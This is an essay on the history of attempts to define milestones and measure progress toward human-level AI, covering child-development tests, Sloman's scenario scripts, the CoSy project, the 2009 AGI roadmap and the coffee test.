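A journalist sent Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, the company's publicity about an "Infant Turing Test". In *Re: Turing Test question*, Harnad (2001) replied that no such test exists, because Turing's test requires a machine to do everything a real person can do, for a lifetime if necessary. He thought that researchers would still need models of infants and toddlers on the way to a machine that could pass. But he noted that eighteen-month-olds are not good at writing letters, and that HAL would have to become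 a robot with senses and movement.

### Would a machine grow up in the same order?

Child development gave these projects ready-made milestones. Piaget's tasks and the language norms existed before anyone applied them to machines, so a builder could not easily shape them to suit a favourite design. Others have drawn on child development for the same reason. Aaron Sloman argued for modelling a child aged two to five, and participants in a 2009 workshop used developmental psychology when they tried to merge the rival roadmaps. More recently, Moore, Oakes and Romero (2022) described a testbed for AI based on infants' abilities, meant to extend earlier benchmarks such as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

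Even for children, the order is less settled than a list of stages suggests. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) reviewed later research on Piaget's two middle stages, including work on getting preschoolers to succeed at concrete operational tasks. The encyclopedia article *Piaget's theory of cognitive development* describes an objection from some psychologists, who think that separate mental faculties develop on their own timetables. If so, a child at a given age has a collection of abilities that usually appear together, but a machine might acquire them separately.

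Treister-Goren and Hutchens, who made HAL, had already seen this in other conversational programs. They noted that a program might produce sentences as complex as a five-year-old's but use pronouns like a nine-month-old. Averaging the two ages gives just under three years, which describes neither ability. The researchers therefore measured several aspects of language separately, which is sensible, but separate scores no longer place the program at a single stage of a child's growth.

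Human tests can also lose their meaning when a machine takes them. Goertzel (2011) gave the example of verbal analogies in an email discussion that he copied below *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, a blog post he wrote with Jared Wigmore. People who solve verbal analogies well tend to have many other useful abilities, but the narrow programs that solved them reasonably well had none of those abilities. Psychologists can use a short test because it predicts what else a person can do, but researchers have to establish that connection again for a new kind of machine.

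### Passing the test without growing up

An eighteen-month-old who says "daddy gone" is interesting largely because of the development that follows. A program can pass an infant's test without being able to develop further. For example, a programmer can make a simulated figure look for a hidden ball just by storing the ball's last position when it disappears. The figure will then walk to the right place every time without learning anything.

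One remedy is to examine how a system got its abilities. Commenting on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore suggested that anyone claiming a system could make coffee in a strange kitchen should also show how it had learned the earlier skills. Goertzel thought this was sensible but easy to fake, since someone could program the finished ability and have the system reveal it one step at a time. Freezing the code and letting outsiders choose the lessons would make faking much harder. HAL would have needed such a check because the company had built two major versions of it, so some of its progress, unlike a child's, may have come from reprogramming.

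Goertzel and Wigmore suspected a deeper problem with all intermediate tests. If a human-level AI needs ten components that work closely together, a version with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might do almost nothing. Components that must work together are also harder to build than ones that work alone, so a simple, specialised program would probably beat the unfinished general one on any particular test. They concluded that researchers should not worry much if a project lacks impressive early results.

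That conclusion is convenient for people who have no impressive early results, but Goertzel and Wigmore presented their argument as a conjecture and said they would celebrate a good test if somebody found one. If they were right, Piaget's stages could track how a finished system learned but would reveal little about its construction, which Goertzel's team was still working on. A newborn already has a whole brain and only has to develop and learn, whereas Goertzel had described Novamente in 2007 as perhaps 40 percent implemented. Yudkowsky's milestones at least covered construction, with components that first run separately and then produce a thought together.

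### How capable is a "toddler-level" machine?

Comparing machines with children also affected judgements about safety. In 2010, on LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky had founded, a commenter quoted Goertzel as saying that the first human-level AGIs would not rapidly make themselves far more intelligent because "they won't be smart enough to do that". Goertzel wrote that only people associated with the Singularity Institute thought an early, "toddler-level" AGI had a meaningful chance of doing so. He added that nearly all learning involves some self-modification, and that it is hard to distinguish the two rigorously.

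Several people replied that he was generalising from humans. One joked that "toddlers self-modify into people using brains made out of meat". Another disagreed, because growing and learning are different from understanding the architecture of one's own mind and deliberately improving it, which neither toddlers nor adults can do. But this commenter expected an AI's source code to be easier to understand than a brain, and the AI to probably have more talent for improving it. The commenter thought "toddler-level" was misleading because a machine might match a toddler by some measures and greatly exceed an adult by others.

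The last point is right, and HAL's mixed language ages support it. But it does not show that an early AGI could redesign itself, since a system could be superhuman at arithmetic and still be unable to improve its own learning. Goertzel had a reason for his doubts that did not depend on the comparison with toddlers. In 2002, he had told Yudkowsky that rewriting code intelligently was harder than mastering human language. Finding out whether a particular machine could redesign itself would require testing how well it improves software, which no test for toddlers measures.

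## Can hundreds of small scenarios measure progress?

Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, also took the young child as his model, but he did not divide childhood into stages. He wanted to write hundreds of short scripts describing things a child can do and judge a robot by which scripts it could act out.

The idea grew out of a November 2002 meeting on cognitive systems held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, whose director, Tony Tether, asked for metrics of progress. *Documents about Proposal GC-5 'Architecture of Brain and Mind'* dates Sloman's draft answer to 19 December. In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, Sloman argued that people can often judge a complex project better from a description of what it has and has not achieved than from a number. The description has to be precise enough for an objective assessment, and it has to let people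 rank at least some achievements by difficulty and depth, or nobody could support a claim of progress.

### A grand challenge without a finishing line

Sloman's notes also supported a British plan. In 2002 the UK Computing Research Committee asked computer scientists for research goals that might take a decade or two. A workshop in Edinburgh discussed 109 submissions and produced seven proposals, according to *Grand Challenges in Computing* (Hoare and Milner, 2004). Sloman championed the fifth, "The Architecture of Brain and Mind", which aimed to explain how brains and minds work by building models of both. He proposed a 15-to-20-year target of building a robot with some of a young child's general intelligence. It would find its way around a home, do some of the housework, discuss simple stories, and know what it was doing and why.

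Being named a Grand Challenge brought no funding. In *Architecture of Brain and Mind*, a set of slides he kept revising until 2008, Sloman (2004) wrote that most of Britain's best-known and most experienced AI researchers had shown no interest. He suspected that one reason was the lack of guaranteed funding and another was fear of repeating AI's failed predictions.

The organisers wanted each challenge to have clear criteria for success or failure. BCS's *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge* also calls for intermediate goals that bring some benefit even if the whole project fails. This was awkward for Sloman, whose challenge had no definite end. In the proposal's manifesto, *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, he compared it to curing cancer, where doctors can already cure some forms but nobody can name the achievement that would finish the job. He thought this made milestones more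 necessary, because without them many researchers would claim to be contributing and "simply continue what they were going to do anyway".

Sloman suggested working backwards. A team would describe the robot it eventually wanted to build, simplify the description until it seemed achievable in 20 years, and then simplify it again for 10, 5, 3 and 1 years. Yudkowsky had also worked backwards in *The Plan to Singularity*, but most of his steps were pieces of software, while Sloman's milestones were robot behaviours.

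### Why a child of two to five

Sloman compared three possible targets: a newborn that researchers would train, an adult-like personal assistant (which DARPA favoured), and a child aged between two and five.

Sloman thought newborns were too hard to study because they do so little that an observer can interpret. He also doubted that general learning mechanisms would be enough, although the makers of HAL had thought they would be. Evolution had probably equipped infants with something more specific, in his view, and anyone who built an artificial newborn would have to guess what it was. An adult's expertise, by contrast, mixes biology with one culture and one person's history, so he expected an artificial assistant to contain a lot of ad hoc engineering.

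A child of two to five talks, handles objects and asks for help, so researchers have much more to observe, and psychologists have already recorded a great deal of it. A child this age can also move to almost any culture and grow up as a member of it, which Sloman took as a sign that the child's abilities are still mostly general.

Sloman also argued that understanding a five-year-old's mind first would help scientists work out what is in a newborn, since whatever is there must be able to produce that mind. This would narrow the possibilities, but probably not to one, and a robot built directly as a five-year-old might be unable to develop further. Sloman did not insist on this order, and thought different groups could try the newborn and the older child in parallel, provided they kept talking to one another.

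### Three kinds of script

Sloman uses "scenario" to mean a "mini-film-script" for an episode in which the child or robot displays some ability. In a meta-scenario, the robot also shows some understanding of what it did. It might explain a decision, say what would have happened if it had acted differently, or say why it did not do something.

Freddy, a robot built in Edinburgh in the early 1970s, shows why Sloman wanted both scenarios and meta-scenarios. Freddy could assemble a toy car from its parts. If the parts lay in a heap and it could not recognise them, it looked for something long and thin sticking out, gripped it and moved it from side to side. This usually broke up the heap, so Freddy could carry on. Sloman pointed out that a visitor named Chris Brown had thought of this trick and programmed it. Freddy did not understand why it was shaking the heap, so it would have passed a scenario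 about sorting out jumbled parts but failed the matching meta-scenario.

Negative scenarios describe related things that a project will not attempt. Sloman included them because people read too much into descriptions of what a machine can do. A team whose robot carries cups to the table might add a script in which the cups are full of hot tea and mark it as outside the project. The team would then have to say whether it excluded that task for technical, ethical or commercial reasons.

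### The box on the high shelf

Sloman's main example has thirteen steps. In step 1, a child wants a box from a high shelf, climbs a ladder that is already in place, picks up the box and climbs down. In step 2, the box is too far to one side, so the child climbs down, moves the ladder and tries again. In step 3, the ladder is lying at the far end of the room, and the child has to drag it over and lift it against the wall.

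In the next two steps, the child also answers questions. When asked why he is climbing the ladder, he says something like "To get the box" (step 4). "To get to the top of the ladder" would also be true but odd, and Sloman wanted to know what a robot must understand to see that. The child must also be able to say why he is moving the ladder (step 5). A sensible answer depends on the situation. For example, if another ladder is already nearer the box, he might say that it looks unsafe or that somebody has just painted it.

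Steps 6 to 8 are about safety. The child knows that a ladder is unsafe to climb if its foot is right up against the wall, and can say what happens if the foot is further out. In step 8, another child's ladder is too short to reach the shelf at a safe angle. The robot suggests moving the foot closer to the wall, offers to hold the bottom, and explains that this will stop the ladder from tipping.

This takes a fair grasp of geometry. A 3-metre ladder with its foot 1.5 metres from the wall reaches about 2.6 metres up. With its foot half a metre from the wall, it reaches about 2.96 metres but tips backwards more easily. The robot has to know that a steeper ladder reaches higher but is more likely to tip, and that a helper can reduce the danger, though it doesn't have to calculate any of this.

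In step 9 the child has no ladder and builds one from rungs and rails with holes in them, using a mallet. In step 10 the rungs fit loosely, and the child assembles the ladder but refuses to climb it. The child must explain why in step 11 and suggest a remedy in step 12, such as nails, glue or something to wedge the rungs in place. In step 13 the child returns to the earlier tasks and must become faster and more fluent with practice.

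The robot's refusal to climb in step 10 is weak evidence by itself, since a robot with a broken leg motor would also stay on the ground. The refusal is informative only if the same robot climbs the sound ladder in step 9, and the explanation in step 11 makes the evidence stronger.

Explanations can mislead as well. One program might control the climbing while another generates a plausible reason from the scene. To catch this, a tester could send the robot up the same ladder ten times, five to get the box and five to change a light bulb beside it. A program that always answered "To get the box" would be right only half the time.

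Sloman stressed how little the ladder example covers. All the objects are rigid, nothing is hidden, and there is no water, sand or mud. Nobody competes, bargains, gets hungry or loses their temper. A real project would need several hundred scenarios, or even thousands, such as dressing dolls, making tea, arguing about where to have a picnic and discussing what to do about a naughty child. He believed every robot then in existence would fail the meta-scenarios.

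### What a points total hides

The steps are numbered from 1 to 13 but are only partly ordered, like the states on Yudkowsky's grid. Steps 10, 11 and 12 each extend the one before, but steps 3 and 4 both extend step 1 in different directions. A robot could learn to drag a ladder across a room without being able to give a reason for anything, or learn to give reasons without being able to drag the ladder. Sloman wrote that a total ordering "would be much harder to justify".

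He nevertheless showed how to produce a number for those who wanted one. Suppose a project has 200 scenarios, arranged roughly by sophistication. It gives points for various groups of tasks and sets a timetable:

| End of year | Total points | Average points per year since the previous target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 |
| 5 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 | 200 | 28 |

These figures were only an illustration. On this timetable, a project exactly on schedule halfway through would have 30% of its ten-year total and would then have to score nearly three times as fast as in the previous two years. A funder deciding at that point whether to continue would be relying heavily on the forecast.

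Sloman warned that any such measure would "necessarily be misleading", because it reduces a complex evaluation to one dimension. Suppose each ladder step is worth 10 points and two robots each score 40. The first passes steps 1, 2, 3 and 9. It can fetch the box, move a ladder, drag one across the room and build one from parts, but it cannot answer a question. The second passes steps 1, 4, 6 and 7. It can fetch the box if the ladder is already in the right place, say why it is climbing, and answer questions about where the foot of the ladder should go, but it can't move a ladder or build one.

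Both robots have 40 points, exactly the target for year 3. Each has three abilities that the other lacks, so neither is ahead. If the funder values answers to questions at 15 points each, the second robot leads by 55 to 40. If moving and building ladders are worth 15 instead, the first robot leads by the same margin. The lead changes with the funder's priorities, even though the robots stay the same.

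Whenever every scenario is worth the same number of points, two robots that tie have either passed exactly the same scenarios or each passed some that the other failed. If one had passed everything the other did and more, it would have a higher score. A project that reports points should therefore also list the scenarios each robot passed and failed. Such a list is close to the structural description Sloman wanted.

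### Could anyone enforce the safeguard?

To guard against special-purpose programs like Freddy's heap-shaking, Sloman required the robot to pass a large set of scenarios "in a non-ad-hoc way", without having been programmed, designed or trained specifically for each one. He expected this to constrain the design very strongly.

Using hundreds of scenarios helps less than it might seem, because a large project could write a special-purpose program for each one. If each program takes two person-months, 200 of them take 400 person-months, or about 33 person-years. Testing combinations of abilities is a better defence against this. Sloman wanted scenarios in which one ability helps, interrupts or conflicts with another, and 200 abilities make 19,900 pairs. At the same rate, writing a separate program for every pair would take more than 3,300 person-years. Most of those pairs would be too dull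 to test, but the builders would not know which ones a tester would pick.

The tester could keep some scenarios secret from the builders, as a critic of Voss's engine would have had to do. But Sloman's first use for the scenarios was to guide the project, and engineers cannot work toward scenarios they have not seen. A tester could therefore publish 200 scenarios and hold back another 100 of the same general kinds. A robot that passed 160 of the published scenarios and 70 of the secret ones would have fairly general abilities. If it passed 160 of the published ones but only 15 of the secret ones, it would mostly have learned the published list. The tester would need new secret scenarios for every round, because builders would study the old ones.

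People could still argue about what makes a scenario new. Fetching a ball instead of a box hardly counts. Climbing a rope ladder probably does, because rope bends, so the robot's knowledge of rigid rails no longer applies. Sloman's list of what the ladder example omits would be a good source of such changes.

Even a fair test of this kind shows little about how the robot works. Sloman conceded that his scenarios were "relatively shallow", because infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The rule against ad hoc solutions is therefore partly an internal milestone, like Voss's ban on task-specific programming. Sloman still thought that any working model that satisfied the scenarios would be a considerable achievement, and that researchers could then compare rival models by the usual scientific standards.

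Because the robot would be a much simplified version of a child, critics might say that its builders had simplified the problem until they could solve it. Sloman's further check was whether the robot proved useful to blind or disabled people, which he thought would be evidence that the simplifications were not "cheating". A stranger's home would be a harder test than a laboratory, although a narrow machine can be useful too.

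### What the CoSy project built

Sloman and his colleagues tried the method in CoSy, short for "Cognitive Systems for Cognitive Assistants". The European Commission funded the project from September 2004 to August 2008, according to the University of Birmingham's *FP6 IP* page. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist in Stockholm, coordinated groups in Sweden, Britain, Germany, Slovenia and France.

CoSy's *Cognitive Systems Integrated Project Summary*, from April 2004, set the abilities of a child a few years old as a long-term goal and acknowledged that the project could not reach it. It worked back from that goal to three scenarios. The Explorer would learn its way around a building. The PlayMate would handle objects on a table, for example by copying a structure someone else had built. The Philosopher, building on the other two, would explain what it had done and why, and what would have happened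 if it had done something else. Each scenario was far broader than a step in the ladder example and closer in scope to one of Voss's test domains.

Two of the three became working systems. *CoSy @ Onassis* (Christensen, 2006), a lecture given halfway through the project, still listed the Philosopher with the others. The project's final book, *Cognitive Systems* (Christensen, Kruijff and Wyatt, 2010), describes two "demonstrator scenarios" and has a chapter each on the Explorer and PlayMate systems, but none on a Philosopher system. Sloman contributed a chapter on "philosophical robotics" instead. The part of the plan closest to his meta-scenarios thus seems to have remained mostly theory.

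The book does contain a good meta-scenario, a story about an imaginary household robot called Fido. Fido clears the dinner table but moves the glasses to one side. When its owner asks why, it answers that its movements can be clumsy, so it will load the glasses after the objects that might break them. Christensen and colleagues called the story "deliberately futuristic".

The systems they did build took an enormous amount of work. The first demonstrators were ready after 12 months, according to Christensen's *Lessons and Outlook* (2010). The team also wrote a software toolkit for connecting the parts of a robot's mind and released it as open source. Liarokapis's *Next generation cognitive robots* (2008) reports that the toolkit had already led to several spin-off projects. *Lessons Learnt from Scenario-Based Integration* (Hawes, Zillich and Jensfelt, 2010) says that almost everyone in the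 project, from undergraduates to professors, had written code for a demonstrator, and that planners regularly underestimate this effort. Some of the team had previously built systems that could do more within a single domain. Voss had expected this trade-off between generality and performance.

If two broad scenarios required that much labour, a points table with 200 entries would have been of little use to CoSy, because most entries would have stayed at zero for all four years.

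Scenarios were more useful for identifying problems than for measuring progress. While working on the PlayMate, Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues tried to list what a robot needs in order to see, handle and think about ordinary objects (*Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics*, 2006). It may have to represent flexible objects, hidden surfaces, materials that behave differently, and several causes acting at once. They concluded that no AI system came close to having all these abilities, and that the problem was much harder than researchers had recognised.

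Sloman's notes also contributed to a European effort to write a research roadmap for cognitive systems. After a planning meeting at Munich Airport in January 2007, he argued that familiar words such as "robust", "flexible" and "autonomous" needed careful analysis before anyone used them to set goals for publicly funded projects. A scenario avoids some of this vagueness because observers can see whether the robot refuses to climb the loose ladder.

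Neither the projects nor the roadmap settled how to measure progress. Dillmann, Asfour and Argyros later reviewed the field and found that successful systems still mostly worked in "sunshine" environments, and that nobody could transfer their skills to new tasks without a costly redesign of ad hoc solutions, which Sloman's safeguard was meant to exclude. They called for measurable challenges in open-ended scenarios. Gomila and Müller wrote *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* for a later European research network, whose project description stated that the field still needed "questions or challenges that define progress".

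## How were the rival roadmaps compared, and why were they hard to merge?

The early planners chose milestones that suited their own theories of the mind, so nobody could use one planner's list to judge another's project. In May 2002, Goertzel tried to compare the designs directly by drafting a common set of questions, "Questions about any Would-Be AGI System". He planned to improve the draft with other people's suggestions, answer the questions for Novamente, and then persuade other designers to answer them too.

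### Nearly 140 questions

The amended version has nearly 140 questions under 27 headings. A designer had to explain how the system represents a concept, an event, or somebody's mistaken belief, such as "Pei believes the Earth is flat". Other questions covered what gets the system's attention, what makes it forget, whether it can change its built-in goals, and whether different copies would have different personalities. Goertzel also wanted a rough estimate of the memory and processing power needed for human-level intelligence.

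Goertzel did not ask what a system could already do, what it should be able to do next, or what would show that the design was wrong. A designer who had written no code could have answered all of his questions, perhaps more neatly than one with a running program. The answers would have helped designers understand one another, but they could not have shown which project was ahead.

Goertzel admitted that the list leaned toward his own approach. He was more interested in hearing about questions he had left out than about ones that did not apply to someone's system, and that sort of feedback makes a list longer but not more neutral. He asked about 12 kinds of knowledge in his first version and 28 in the amended one. Several of the additions, such as hierarchies of terms, fuzzy words and XML output, match features of Cyc that Stephen Reed, then at Cycorp, described on SL4 on the list's date.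 Reed may well have suggested them.

Reed was more candid than most in his comparison, listing what Cyc lacked as well as what it had. Cyc had over 100,000 terms and a million facts, but it did not pursue goals or start tasks of its own. Reed acknowledged that an average of ten facts per term fell far short of what an AI needs to know about a concept. He also described a three-step route from Cyc to a seed AI. Cycorp would first extend Cyc's vocabulary to describe its own behaviour, then let the stored knowledge govern some behaviour. Nearly all the difficulty is in the third step, which was to "elaborate that behavior to create the Seed AI".

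Four years later, Goertzel collected answers to a simpler list of questions from Stan Franklin, Pei Wang and Alexei Samsonovich, and added his own. *Four Contemporary AGI Designs* (Franklin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2006) printed the answers unaltered. Franklin had suggested at a 2006 workshop that his own design, LIDA, could also serve as a framework for discussing other people's. Goertzel based most of the new questions on it, so the framework again came from one of the people being compared.

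### What Voss thought was wrong with the others

Voss compared the designs by criticising them in a part of his 2002 chapter that he wrote with Shane Legg. He cared mainly about whether a project aimed at general intelligence and whether its system formed concepts from its own senses and actions.

Cyc did badly on the second. Its staff could enter facts about cats and dogs, but Cyc had never seen an animal, and Voss and Legg doubted that the concepts could mean anything to it. Harnad had named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Voss and Legg also thought Cyc had no way to acquire knowledge by itself. Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, had a body with a head, eyes, arms and hands, but its builders were studying elementary social and physical interaction, which Voss and Legg considered too narrow.

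Voss and Legg thought Novamente was probably the closest project to their own. Its lower levels behaved somewhat like a neural network, while its upper levels used structures written by its designers to represent logic, cause, space and time. Voss and Legg expected those structures to bring in meanings that the system had not learned for itself. They also expected them to make the system brittle, or prone to fail when circumstances differed from what its programmers had foreseen. Legg knew the earlier system well because he had once worked for Goertzel.

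Voss had chosen both criteria, so it is unsurprising that only his design did well on them. He and Legg claimed that it avoided the old problems because all its knowledge came from interacting with an environment. This was an overstatement, because Voss's engineers wrote the feature extractors that determined what the system could detect. Voss and Legg also compared no results, and nobody had tested Novamente in Voss's maze or Cyc on naming objects in a room.

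In June 2002, a subscriber to the Extropians list took a different approach to Cyc in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, judging the project by its own stated goals. The subscriber concluded that it had met virtually none of them, despite millions of dollars and hundreds of person-years of work. The evidence was thin, since the subscriber described only one public evaluation and knew of no later one like it. The argument did not depend on a theory of how words get their meaning, but it did depend on a record of what the project had set out to do, so it could not have been made against a project with no published goals.

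### The Tennessee workshop

A fairer comparison needed targets that rival projects would accept. In 2008 Goertzel wrote that it was "not so hard" to recognise human-level AGI once someone had achieved it, but that assessing incremental progress was "a much subtler matter". Besides his preschool tests, he suggested testing AIs in existing online schools. The AI researchers John Laird and Pat Langley held workshops on evaluation in late 2008 and early 2009. In October 2009, Goertzel and Itamar Arel brought researchers to the University of Tennessee to start a joint roadmap.

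One participant, J. Storrs Hall, described the weekend in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. He wrote that a recent roadmap had shown that nanotechnology's most ambitious goal was feasible. The AI researchers had a more basic problem: "we don't really know how intelligence works". They could not say which pieces were essential, or whether intelligence came from a few powerful principles or "a huge kludge of random techniques".

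The group therefore began with behaviour and looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded program could. The best-known candidate was the Turing test. Hall reported that people considered it too hard, and also a test of the wrong thing, because a machine has to fool a judge as well as be intelligent.

Twelve researchers, including Adams, Arel, Goertzel and Hall, published the outcome in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They wrote that, apart from technical and theoretical problems, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

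### Employment as the finish line

They had no agreed definition of general intelligence, so they adopted a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted systems that started with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He opposed building a special-purpose system for each job.

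Nilsson also proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. This measure works better late in development than early on. On a list of 100 jobs, a general system that can do 90% of the work in every job but cannot complete any job alone scores zero, while five narrow programs that can each do one whole job together score 5%. The score also does not reflect Nilsson's preference for systems that learn, so evaluators would have to check for learning separately.

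The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later leaned toward the same goal. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's licence. Probably no single person could pass every exam on a long list, so MIRI considered the test a little unfair to the machine, but it expected an AGI to train itself in the skills much faster than a person could. Unlike the institute's 2001 milestones, these exams could test a system of any design.

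### Requirements for every design

Adams and colleagues took their requirements from Laird and Robert Wray, who had listed eight characteristics of suitable tasks and environments and twelve requirements for the system. For example, the environment should contain complex objects and other agents, and the system should learn continually and know something about its own thinking. Adams and colleagues added that the environment must be open, so that a system could not rely on a fixed library of objects and events.

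They also changed the first requirement. Laird and Wray had asked for a "fixed structure for all tasks", which would have ruled out the self-rebuilding systems that Yudkowsky and Goertzel had in mind. The new version allows a system to change its structure dramatically, as long as it makes the changes itself and programmers don't have to reprogram it for each new task. This is close to Voss's ban on task-specific programming.

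Another item requires the system to "realize a symbol system". Researchers who build neural networks might accept this if the symbols could emerge from training, but they would be unlikely to start from it. Adams and colleagues conceded that each school of research would write a slightly different list, and they thought their own requirements were probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

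### A map without a route

A technology roadmap usually shows a single line of milestones from a known starting point to an agreed result, but at first the group had neither. Researchers in robotics and neural networks often wanted a system to see and move before it used language, while those who favoured logic preferred to start with language and inference. Voss and Reed had disagreed about the same thing. Choosing a single order at the start of the collaboration would have meant telling some participants that they were doing their research backwards.

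Adams and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of a highway map, which shows the towns and lets drivers choose a route. The vertical axis shows Piaget's four stages of childhood. The horizontal axis shows three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who stressed the social side of development. The first is internalisation, in which children who think aloud gradually learn to think silently. The second is the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can do with help but not alone. The third is "tools of intellectual adaptation", such as the books and calculators that a culture hands down.

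The horizontal axis doesn't really work as a scale because Vygotsky's three ideas describe things that happen together, whereas Piaget's stages follow one another. A toddler with a picture book is already using a cultural tool, and an adult can still do more with a good teacher than without one. Researchers could place a project roughly on the vertical axis, but they would have trouble placing it on the horizontal one.

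The group also listed fourteen areas of ability, including perception, memory, attention, planning, emotion, social interaction and arithmetic. They called the list an intuitive aid, not a rigorous method. Its main purpose was to stop researchers from choosing only tasks that their favourite environment made easy. A team working in a simulated world without other agents, for instance, could see from the list that it was not testing cooperation.

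### The seven scenarios

Adams and colleagues defined a scenario as an environment, a set of tasks to do in it, and assumptions about how the system interacts with it. One such scenario could contain dozens of Sloman's short scripts. They chose this form because a task means little without its setting. For example, a car that could drive itself across a desert needed considerable rethinking before it could drive in a city. They counted seven scenarios but described six under separate headings, perhaps because they counted the robot and virtual preschools as two.

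| Scenario | Task | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn a wide range of games, including unfamiliar ones | Scores, and the time taken to learn |
| Preschool, with a robot or a virtual figure | Build with blocks, play ball, talk, act out roles | Versions of psychologists' tests for young children |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum | The assessments that children take |
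| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, or describe a film in words | Comparison with other systems and with children |
| School | Study in a real high-school class as a figure on a screen | Academic progress, approach to problems, social behaviour |
| Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Coffee to the householder's taste, served in another room |

In the video-game scenario, the system would get only the picture, the sound and a controller, with no access to the game's program. It would experience its score as pleasure or pain. The developers would not know all the games in advance. Adams and colleagues thought that even Pong, a simple tennis game from 1972, might be too hard to start with. The most advanced games would include three-dimensional ones such as *Half-Life*.

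One preschool task tests whether the system understands that people can be wrong. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the tester asks the system where Sam thinks the ball is. The right answer is the red box, but a system that only keeps track of the ball will answer the blue box. In another task, the system learns to build a pyramid from blocks through imitation and rewards. It has to learn faster when the teacher also explains in words.

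The reading scenario requires more than understanding text. In the earliest books, much of the story is in the pictures, so the system has to match the characters in the text to the ones in the drawings. Later it has to judge the author's purpose and look for misinformation, as a critic would. The story scenario is less about a school curriculum and more about translating between words and moving images. Every system would get the same material, so researchers could compare designs that have motives and act in a world against simpler ones that only process what they receive.

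In the school scenario, the system receives the lesson as symbols, so it does not need to see or hear. Hidden staff can do the speech recognition and scene analysis if no program can. Researchers could therefore study classroom learning without waiting for better machine vision. However, the staff would have to avoid doing some of the system's thinking, since deciding what matters in a busy classroom is part of understanding it. Testers could assess the system's own work, survey its classmates, and measure whether its presence affected how much they learned.

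### Where does making coffee belong?

Hall proposed the coffee test and named it after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, and serve the coffee in another room. It may ask the householder questions but may not have physical help. It should be able to handle going to the wrong door or being unwelcome, and should know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

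Hall thought the test would be hard to pass with special-purpose code, for an economic reason. Anyone who only wanted a robot to make coffee could build a coffeemaker into it more cheaply than they could make it work in unfamiliar kitchens. That ability would be worth the money only in a robot that could learn other chores too. The argument is good for customers but weaker for researchers, who might spend a great deal on hand-written code to win a prize or a grant.

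People who agreed that the test was worthwhile disagreed about how close to AGI a system would have to be to pass it. Adams and colleagues called it an equivalent of the Turing test for AI with a body, which implies that a system that passed would be close. MIRI listed it among four possible definitions of AGI, but thought it was probably easier than earning a university degree or passing Nilsson's test. In the 2011 post on partial progress, Goertzel and Wigmore gave it as an example of a test for intermediate progress, and said many researchers would suspect that a narrow system could pass it. Goertzel was also one of the twelve who wrote in 2012 that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat".

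### What the group left open

Adams and colleagues decided against turning the roadmap into a competition. Contest organisers have to decide which tasks matter most or come first, and the group expected researchers to lose interest if those choices did not suit their own approach. The group hoped instead that teams would work on the same scenarios in parallel and learn from one another. It left the detailed tasks and measures for later and invited other researchers to help.

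They also worried about a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs with a simple selector that picks the right one for each task. To discourage this, they suggested a few dozen closely related tasks in a setting the builders could not fully predict, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of one chosen in advance. Many of their fourteen areas also involve learning, so even a bundle would need programs that could learn substantially.

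The group gave a rough way to judge progress. A system that performed well on tasks covering 25% of the fourteen areas (about four), in several scenarios, would have made interesting progress. Its builders could claim very substantial progress at 50% (seven areas) and could say they had almost reached the goal at 90% (about thirteen). The group presented this as a qualitative guide and said there was no obvious way to derive a precise measure.

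### Why a half-built mind might score badly

These percentages are most useful if abilities arrive gradually as a project advances, but Goertzel suspected that abilities would not arrive that way. He and Wigmore called a system's property "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. They proposed that general intelligence is tricky because its parts have to help one another, which they called cognitive synergy. Their example of a mind that needs ten components was based on this idea.

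Suppose such a system would score 90 out of 100 on some test with all ten parts, 20 with eight parts and 3 with six. A team that goes from six parts to eight has done a fifth of the job but gained only 17 points. A small team might write a narrow program for the test and score 50. The general project would score below that program until it had its ninth or tenth part, even if the work was going well.

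Synergy gives the narrow program an advantage only if, as Goertzel and Wigmore claim, parts that must cooperate are harder to build than parts that work alone. Goertzel's team had seen this difficulty in OpenCog, its open-source successor to Novamente.

A reader named Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, recognised the problem from patients with brain injuries. Psychologists can reliably measure that a patient has trouble planning, but planning depends on several mental processes, so they can't tell from the test which one the injury has damaged. They would like simpler tasks that isolate each process. But Michael noted that in AI, simpler tasks are probably the easiest for narrow programs to do.

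Richard Loosemore was more pessimistic than Goertzel. He wrote that engineers rely on being able to make small improvements in behaviour with only small changes in design. He expected this to fail often for general intelligence, so that a slightly better system might need a massive redesign that nobody could find. He proposed staying as close as possible to the human mind, on the theory that evolution had already found designs that could be improved gradually. Laird and Wray had raised a related concern that a design meeting some of their requirements might be impossible to extend to the rest.

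The synergy argument is compatible with the percentages in the 2012 article because the ten parts are components and the fourteen areas are abilities. If Goertzel was right, an integrated system that showed half the abilities would already have most of its components, so it would be more than halfway to AGI. But a bundle of narrow programs might also show half the abilities and still be far from AGI.

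### Attempts to find a better measure

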